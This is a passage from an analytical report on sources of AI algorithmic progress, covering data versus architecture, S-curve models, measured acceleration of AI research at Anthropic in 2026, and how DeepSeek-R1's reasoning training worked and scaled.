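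But at the smallest scale in these experiments, the transformer was only about eight times as efficient as the LSTM. The rest of its advantage appeared as companies spent more on computing. A developer who adopted it in 2017 and only scaled it up afterwards would have gotten most of the later gains without any further ideas. Forecasts of future models that multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency can therefore mislead, because much of the measured efficiency growth resulted from growing compute and might not continue if compute stopped growing. This matters for forecasting how far automation alone could accelerate research.

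The rebalancing supports the paradigm view less than its inclusion in the 88 per cent suggests, because it was a better measurement, not a new concept. The transformer is then the only conceptual leap in the calculation, or one of two if mixture-of-experts counts as one. One or two leaps are too few to estimate how often they happen or when to expect the next.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute that researchers used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of the 2023 budget above, and ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2.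 A quarter needed almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers only had to check that they worked.

Barnett's figures are lower bounds on the compute researchers used. He counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and exploratory work. He also left out the earlier research each idea built on and later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028.

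Even so, a lack of compute does not seem to have delayed the transformer. By the estimates above, it was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as the best alternatives at the scale of its first experiments, so a small trial was enough to show its advantage once somebody had thought of it. Other scale-dependent ideas may look useless in small trials, which would make them harder to recognise early.

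### Better data as the main source

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their results could not reflect gains from better data. They did this partly since a model trained on cleaner text may have a lower loss simply because that text is easier to predict. They cite a large comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, though the researchers who made the comparison claimed a factor of ten for their new collection.

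Some researchers think this leaves out the main source of progress. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that few recent algorithmic changes have had a large effect, and that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which he says have almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test.

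Millidge likens comparing Llama 2 with Qwen3 to giving the same exam to a child who has prepared for it since birth and one who has wandered in from the jungle. The prepared child will do better even if both are equally able. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, he says, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He admits that his evidence is thin, and suggests training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 one on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute, to see whether the newer architecture or the newer data helps more.

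Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton's interviewer, and a co-author later ran a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took one openly published training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest data set contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newest contained text chosen by a classifier trained to pick out what was most likely to improve a model.

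One study trained models with different combinations of recipe and data, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

These two gains do not multiply. Patel and Han say that data and recipe improvements were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But they measured a joint improvement in compute efficiency of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. As in the ablation experiments, measuring each improvement separately seems to overstate what they achieve together.

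Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019, after developers had adopted the transformer, so their result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. Both studies found that, at small scale, years of refinement to the transformer brought only modest savings, between 1.3-fold and 3.7-fold depending on the experiment.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it was valuable mainly because it let developers use much more compute without training becoming unstable or running out of memory, which experiments this small can't measure. Better data may matter less at scale, because a large model can still learn from poorer text, while a small one has little capacity and gains a lot from careful selection. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter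 at all.

Results also depend on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, a 2020 data set that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older web pages, probably because the benchmarks consist largely of questions in ordinary English. The ranking might have been quite different on a test of coding skill.

Ho thinks that both data and scale-dependent algorithms were important, though he isn't sure the numbers support either explanation. He points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about three per cent of the training compute. But that three per cent excludes the compute used to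 train the teacher, and some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very rapid progress.

Progress through data is probably the kind that current AI systems could automate most easily. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements look like things automated researchers could find by testing. Such researchers could filter the training text in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version that works best. None of this needs a conceptual leap, so the unoriginal system described at the start of this report could do it.

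However, much of the newer data is made to order rather than filtered. Millidge notes that AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars. Developers also commission detailed copies of websites and other software in which models can practise. He likens this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. He thinks the need for so much human effort suggests that today's models still lack an essential ability to learn, which has made him expect human-level AI slightly later. An automated researcher would have to produce this material itself or keep paying people for it.

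Filtering has a limit too, because most of the data sets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages. Automated researchers would reach the best possible selection sooner, and would then need new text. Developers already use models to write some of it, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works.

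## Stacked S-curves and diminishing returns within a technique

Most techniques have a limit. Filtering web text, for example, yields no further gains once developers have found the best selection. Gains from a technique usually follow an S-curve, starting slowly while people learn to make it work, then growing quickly, and then flattening near the limit.

Some limits on improvement are physical. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small routine that does one calculation on a chip. If it already runs at 50 per cent efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. More often, returns flatten because researchers try the obvious changes first, so later ones tend to be smaller or harder to find.

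### How separate curves add up to a steady rate

A field can progress smoothly even though each of its techniques eventually stops producing gains. Suppose three techniques, X, Y and Z, start three years apart and each eventually improve efficiency tenfold. Each takes six years to deliver its gains, which are small in the first and last years and largest in the middle. The table gives the factor by which each technique improves efficiency in a given year, beginning with the year Y starts.

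| Year | X | Y | Z | Total | Total without Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.12 | – | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 1.47 | – | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 6 | 1.12 | 1.92 | – | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 7 | – | 1.92 | 1.12 | 2.15 | 1.92 |
| 8 | – | 1.47 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 1.47 |
| 9 | – | 1.12 | 1.92 | 2.15 | 1.12 |
| 10 | – | – | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.00 |

Efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.15 each year, the cube root of ten, because a new technique worth a factor of ten starts every three years. Without Z, the third technique, growth slows over three years and then stops. Even with Z, growth starts to slow in year 10 unless a fourth technique has appeared.

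At the end of year 6, the histories with and without Z are identical, so an observer who extrapolated the smooth total would be right in one case and badly wrong in the other, however carefully they studied the historical data. Even in year 7 the two cases differ by only about 12 per cent, a gap far too small to notice when estimates of yearly growth are as uncertain as Ho's. An observer who could separate X from Y would do a little better, because Y's shape would suggest when it was going to fade. But to learn anything about Z, they would have to look for promising small experiments, like the one in which the transformer first beat its rivals.

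The number of techniques also matters. If a hundred small techniques, each worth about seven per cent, had produced the same thousandfold gain, losing one would hardly affect the trend. This is partly why it matters whether past gains came from many refinements or, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, mostly from two changes. Total progress could look smooth in either case.

### The idea-production equation

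Growth economists usually describe research without separating the techniques. Cunningham and colleagues apply an equation to AI that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers (in the scaling law earlier, L meant loss). The exponent λ (lambda) is an elasticity, the percentage change in dA/dt caused by a one per cent change in L. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work.

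The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is zero, a fixed team produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is above zero, each percentage gain takes more work than the last, so growth stays steady only if research effort keeps rising. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of L^λ / A^β, which stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured diminishing returns in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* In their best-known result, doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, an increase of about seven per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

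AI companies have increased their research effort much faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They set the growth of both research effort and algorithmic efficiency at threefold a year, which makes λ/β equal to one.

Suppose a company with those growth rates held its research effort constant, and λ and β were both exactly 1. Efficiency would keep rising but much more slowly, by 2.1-fold in the first year instead of threefold and by only 1.3-fold in the third. After five years it would be about 6.5 times its starting level, compared with 243 times if effort had kept tripling. Tripling effort is hard to sustain, however, because a company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 1.2 million after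 five years.

### The Capabilities Index and the 2024 speed-up

The most widely used record of the overall trend is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, though Epoch AI warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. Another common measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon also sped up, by 40 per cent, in October 2024.

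The April date comes before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September, probably because a trend line with a single bend has to start bending early to fit a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the index itself, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year and other models six.

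This looks like a new S-curve starting on top of an old one, but the three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not targeted such conditions, but notes that it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

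The index's scale is also partly a matter of choice. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the size of each interval, so a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same difference in ability as a step from 85 to 100. A straight line on the index could therefore be a curve on an equally reasonable scale.

Epoch AI proposes to detect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research behind their successors, by looking for an acceleration in the index's scores. But the 2024 speed-up came when developers adopted a new technique, so an observer can't tell from an acceleration alone whether the cause is recursive self-improvement or another new technique.

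### Has pretraining flattened?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The index gives this some support. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI presented in February 2025 as its largest model so far, scored 137.6, five points below o1, a reasoning model it had released ten weeks earlier.

However, GPT-4.5 was the best non-reasoning model up to then by almost two points, so pretraining had not hit a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues describe the index as rising almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. Their estimate of the slope implies that ten times the compute adds about 15 points. Each 15-point step has therefore always required ten times as much compute as the one before. The next step in pretraining had probably become very expensive just as reinforcement learning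 and longer reasoning while the model answers offered cheaper gains.

Scaling up reinforcement learning initially took little extra compute, partly because it started from a low base. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only nine per cent. Another tenfold increase raises the total by 82 per cent, and a third, from 100 units to 1,000, multiplies it by 5.5. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The stages after pretraining already use compute on a similar scale to pretraining, so the leading developers have probably used up most of the room to scale reinforcement learning without a large increase in total compute.

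Longer reasoning has a similar limit, because an answer with ten times as many steps costs roughly ten times as much and makes the user wait longer.

The expected slowdown had not appeared by mid-2026. The best score rose by 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, as fast as before. The argument also covers only the amount of compute. Developers can still find better training tasks and better ways to learn from them, and those improvements have their own S-curves.

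### Picking the low apples

Most models of automated research treat AI systems either as tools that speed up human researchers or as additional researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume instead that agents can find only some of the possible improvements. Agents are like apple-picking robots that are cheap to run but too short to reach the top of the tree. People pick more slowly but can reach every apple.

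In the simplest version, the share of apples remaining is

h × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

The share of apples within the agents' reach is h. (Cunningham and Shetty write it as λ, which already has another meaning here.) The amounts spent on humans and agents are x_H and x_A, and the rates at which they find unpicked apples are r_H and r_A. Humans and agents can both pick the low apples, so the term for those includes both amounts. Only spending on humans reduces the number of high apples left.

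Suppose that agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1), and that the project has a budget of ten units. If all the money goes to agents, 60 per cent of the apples remain, and a larger budget would make no difference. If it all goes to people, 37 per cent remain. The best plan leaves 29 per cent. It spends about 1.8 units on agents, the point at which another unit is worth as much spent on people, and the other 8.2 on people.

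In this example the agents do work that would have cost about four units of human spending, but running them again adds almost nothing. People then remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per unit of money as they would have without help, so the project is ahead but not moving any faster. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-optimised algorithm by about as much as a week of professional work, though elsewhere in the same post they say around a month, "on a very loose reading of the evidence".

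Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of agents to bring a jump in progress followed by a plateau. Terence Tao has described something similar in mathematics. AI had helped solve about fifty of the easiest open problems in one well-known collection, with roughly six hundred left, and he thought the next big advance in models might bring a few more. Cunningham and Shetty say total progress may still look smooth because companies release models often, people also use AI in their own work, and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents.

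The model can also produce runaway progress, because picking more apples may make the next generation of agents taller. If the apples in each newly reachable band raise the next generation's reach by more than the width of that band, each gain will be larger than the last. This depends on how densely apples grow just above the agents' current reach, which nobody has measured for AI research.

Cunningham and Shetty admit that their model is very simple. The tree never grows new branches, the pickers do not learn where to look, and there is no shortage of compute for experiments. The fixed tree is the simplification that matters most to whether new paradigms are needed. A new technique is in effect a new tree, with many low apples that today's agents could pick. An unoriginal automated researcher would then be very useful just after each conceptual advance and much less useful once the low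 apples were gone.

### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an 11-week review of Anthropic's internal data. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

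The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

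Under both the apple-picking model and the S-curves, this could have been a single jump. If a trend of 14 points a year had one extra jump of 12 points, progress that year would look almost twice as fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Anthropic's Mythos model with no other change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training Anthropic completed between July and October 2026, and three points are not many for telling a new slope from a second jump.

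Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The apple-picking model shows how heavily that conclusion depends on compounding. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review and had little confidence in this conclusion. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised another finding in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So the agents probably did not start any new S-curves, though they may have helped people climb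 the existing ones faster.

### Do new curves arrive or do companies buy them?

An optimist can read the long, smooth trend as evidence that AI research reliably produces a new technique before the old one fades. The transformer arrived when researchers were getting little from variations on the LSTM, and reasoning models arrived when pretraining was becoming too expensive. On this view, there is no special reason to expect the next technique to arrive late.

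The other explanation is that companies produced these curves by multiplying their compute and researchers every year. If so, the trend could fade when those inputs stop growing. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from historical data, because the inputs grew throughout the period.

The idea-production equation supports the view that companies got new S-curves by spending more, as does the finding that 88 per cent of the gains Gundlach and colleagues could account for came from scale-dependent changes. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on growing compute with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise A, but this helps only until A reaches T. If compute stopped growing, capability would stall at T², however good the algorithms became. They also offer a more hopeful interpretation,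 which is that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because growing compute made them worth finding. With fixed compute, researchers might have looked for different ones. This is plausible, but there is little evidence either way.

I think the evidence suggests that companies achieved this growth by spending more on inputs. If inputs stopped growing, progress under the equation would slow over several years rather than end abruptly. The inputs may well become harder to increase. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

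AI systems could also supply the extra research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs if each additional index point made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from a model about 16 points above the one available when coding agents appeared. Even that figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high, works out to only nine per cent a point.

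They expect the return to rise as models improve, and later reports from Anthropic's staff give this some support. In informal polls, users of the best internal model in October 2026 put their gain at 12-fold on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If research productivity had actually doubled, and the new model was less than about four and a half points better than Mythos 5, the return would exceed 15 per cent a point. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

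## Were reasoning models a new paradigm?

The speed-up of 2024 began with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They make a good test case because researchers had published most of the ideas behind them years earlier, and because the Chinese company DeepSeek described in detail how it trained its own. A system that only tries known ideas might have produced these models if old ideas just started to work at a larger scale, but today's AI systems might not have if a conceptual leap was needed.

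### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters that had finished pretraining but no later training. They trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, repeating these steps 10,400 times:

1. Take 32 questions whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or coding problems.
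2. Let the model write 16 solutions to each question, with its reasoning first and its final answer last.
3. Reward the solutions that are correct. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known one and runs code against test cases. (Solutions also earn a reward for following the required format.)
4. Adjust the parameters so that solutions become more likely if they did better than the other attempts at the same question, and less likely if they did worse.

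The adjustment depends on each solution's score, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and each earns a reward of 1, while the wrong ones earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each right solution scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only if the base model sometimes solves some of the problems already.

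The rewards covered only the answer and the format, so they did not restrict how the model reasoned. Its solutions grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues present this as the model's own development. But "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum solution length, which they say caused a jump in both length and scores. Some of the change therefore came from a setting the researchers chose.

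The score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. DeepSeek then built the finished R1 by adding a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, about 800,000 other training examples and more reinforcement learning, partly on human preferences. The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but ordinary fine-tuning.

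| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (competition coding, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

R1 also solved 75 per cent of the 2025 AIME, which came out after its training, so it probably had not just memorised the answers. It improved much less at fixing real software. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on those tasks because evaluating them takes so long. The same problem could arise with AI research experiments, which often take hours or days.

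Training R1 was cheap. It took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost $294,000 to rent, excluding pretraining the base model and earlier trials on smaller models. R1 is more expensive to use than an ordinary model because it writes more tokens. On a set of 2024 competition problems, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent.

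### Where the ingredients came from

Every main part of this procedure is older than the first reasoning models:

- In 1992 Ronald Williams published the basic policy-gradient method, which makes a program's successful actions more likely.
- In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems with rewards learned from human preferences. By 2022 OpenAI was using this approach to make language models follow instructions.
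- In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They found that large language models solve more problems when the prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps.
- Also in 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. A model wrote out its reasoning for many questions, the researchers kept the reasoning that led to right answers and trained the model on it, and then they repeated the process.
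- In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to check each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer.

STaR already contained most of DeepSeek's training loop. The main difference is that STaR learned only from successful attempts, while DeepSeek's policy-gradient method also makes failed ones less likely.

DeepSeek tried checking the model's reasoning step by step but gave up because it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was right, and a model in training tends to exploit the checker's mistakes. It also tried the kind of tree search AlphaGo used, but a language model has too many possible continuations to search well. Guo and colleagues say their failures don't prove these methods can't work. Still, the method that succeeded was simpler than some that had looked promising.

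### What was new in 2024

With the idea already public, the likeliest explanations are scale, better base models and a more reliable recipe.

The reinforcement learning for R1 used relatively little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3.75 per cent of the compute used to pretrain R1's base model. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, but only after the approach had worked.

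The base model seems to have mattered more. DeepSeek first tried its method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which consistently failed to improve on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. But size was not the only factor. DeepSeek later got a different 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, to 22.3 per cent on AIME, while the instruction-tuned version of that model had scored 7.9 per cent. The specialised model came out in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so it could not have copied its reasoning from OpenAI's model.

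The training algorithm and its settings also mattered. DeepSeek used its own algorithm, GRPO, which compares solutions with each other and so doesn't need a second large model to predict rewards. In a test on mathematics problems, the usual algorithm, PPO, did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its default value, but nearly as well after the researchers changed that setting. A team that tried the idea earlier with default settings could easily have concluded that it was poor.

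So the most plausible explanation is that base models became good enough at mathematics and code for an old method to find correct solutions to reinforce, at about the time researchers learned how to run that method reliably. This is partly guesswork, because DeepSeek published its account four months after o1-preview had shown that long reasoning improves results, so we can learn less from it about why OpenAI decided to try it.

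### How large the gain was

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. They estimated from it that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, whereas o1 probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than GPT-4o. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, their estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about ten.

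Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies often find improvements worth a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2, and only occasionally about 10.

Part of the gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed about equal shares of the gain to the new training and to the longer reasoning, which would make each worth a factor of about three. But extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

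Ho and Berg regard their estimates as highly uncertain, because they had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The gain also varied a lot between tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement, and scores on a creative writing test barely changed. They suggest that, as in the 2024 speed-up, the gains were largest where a computer can easily check the answers.

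### New abilities or better odds?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this kind of training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

An invented example shows why this measure matters. A base model solves problem A in 5 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 60 per cent of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is ten times the base model's. With 1,000 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only A.

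On every benchmark and model family that Yue and colleagues tested, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 hard problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, gave models new ways of reasoning, because it drew on a stronger teacher.

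But most of the models in their study were small, and the training runs were short. One of the coding models, for example, had 7 billion parameters and was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training in which developers control the order of problems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* likewise holds that reinforcement learning lets models solve some tasks that they could not have solved before in any number of attempts.

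Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence for both sides. They trained one Qwen model and one Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, as in the work of Yue and colleagues, training mostly raised the score on the first attempt and lowered the score after 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved before training, its first-attempt score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its score after 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark. Transfer to other subjects was just as unpredictable. Although the two models were trained on the same problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

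Cheng and colleagues also compared the Qwen model's strategies before and after training, using 16 solutions to each of 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7 per cent of its solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. In one coding problem, all 16 base solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, which is faster.

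This does not show that the strategy was new to the model. If a base model uses a strategy once in 100 attempts on average, there is an 85 per cent chance that it won't use it in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also prove that a model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts just by changing how often it uses each strategy. Their proof assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it does not settle whether training ever creates a new one.

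The distinction between new abilities and better odds also becomes less clear as solutions get longer. Suppose a solution takes 50 correct choices and the base model makes each with probability one half. It will succeed about once in 10^15 attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.95, it will succeed about once in 13. The base model could already make each choice correctly, but nobody could have gotten the whole solution out of it in practice. Yue and colleagues concede something similar when they note that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Their stronger point is that the base models succeeded within 1,024 attempts, which is a realistic number.

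For automated research, the time and compute each attempt takes matter most. A system that proves theorems can make 1,000 attempts if a program checks each one in seconds. That isn't feasible when a system has to train a network to test each idea, so better odds on the first few attempts would be very useful, even if the system lost some unusual ideas as a result.

### How reinforcement learning scales

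Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how results improve with more reinforcement learning. For a fixed model and fixed training data, they fitted this curve:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_C is the share of solutions that are correct after compute C, and R_0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model makes 91 per cent of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99 per cent at 100 times. This is an S-curve with a measurable limit, whereas pretraining loss keeps falling slowly.

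The limit depends on the recipe. Doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer at higher precision raised the limit from 0.52 to 0.61, and choosing a different loss function also raised it considerably. Larger models reached higher limits too. Many other popular changes only helped the model reach the same limit sooner, and some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with more. The researchers' best recipe, ScaleRL, uses only existing methods, and a curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half.

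In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning scales poorly. He thinks most of the gains come from letting models make good use of longer reasoning. He estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more compute for answering takes about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning, or twice as many orders of magnitude. Each new GPT generation used about 100 times more compute for pretraining, and other researchers have estimated that an equal gain takes about 1,000 times more compute for answering. Ord doubles those three orders of magnitude and concludes that the same gain would take about a million times more compute for reinforcement learning.

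In reply, Epoch AI accepts that using more compute for answering is often cheaper, but says that data on reinforcement learning are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues' results partly support this reply, because better training recipes raised the performance ceiling. They also support Ord, because adding compute with the same model and data gives rapidly shrinking gains.

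More recent work has not settled the matter. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and settings such as batch size follow predictable power laws as compute grows, but that few such studies exist. Cheng and colleagues tested two kinds of scaling curve. How well each predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

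### Two tests for a paradigm

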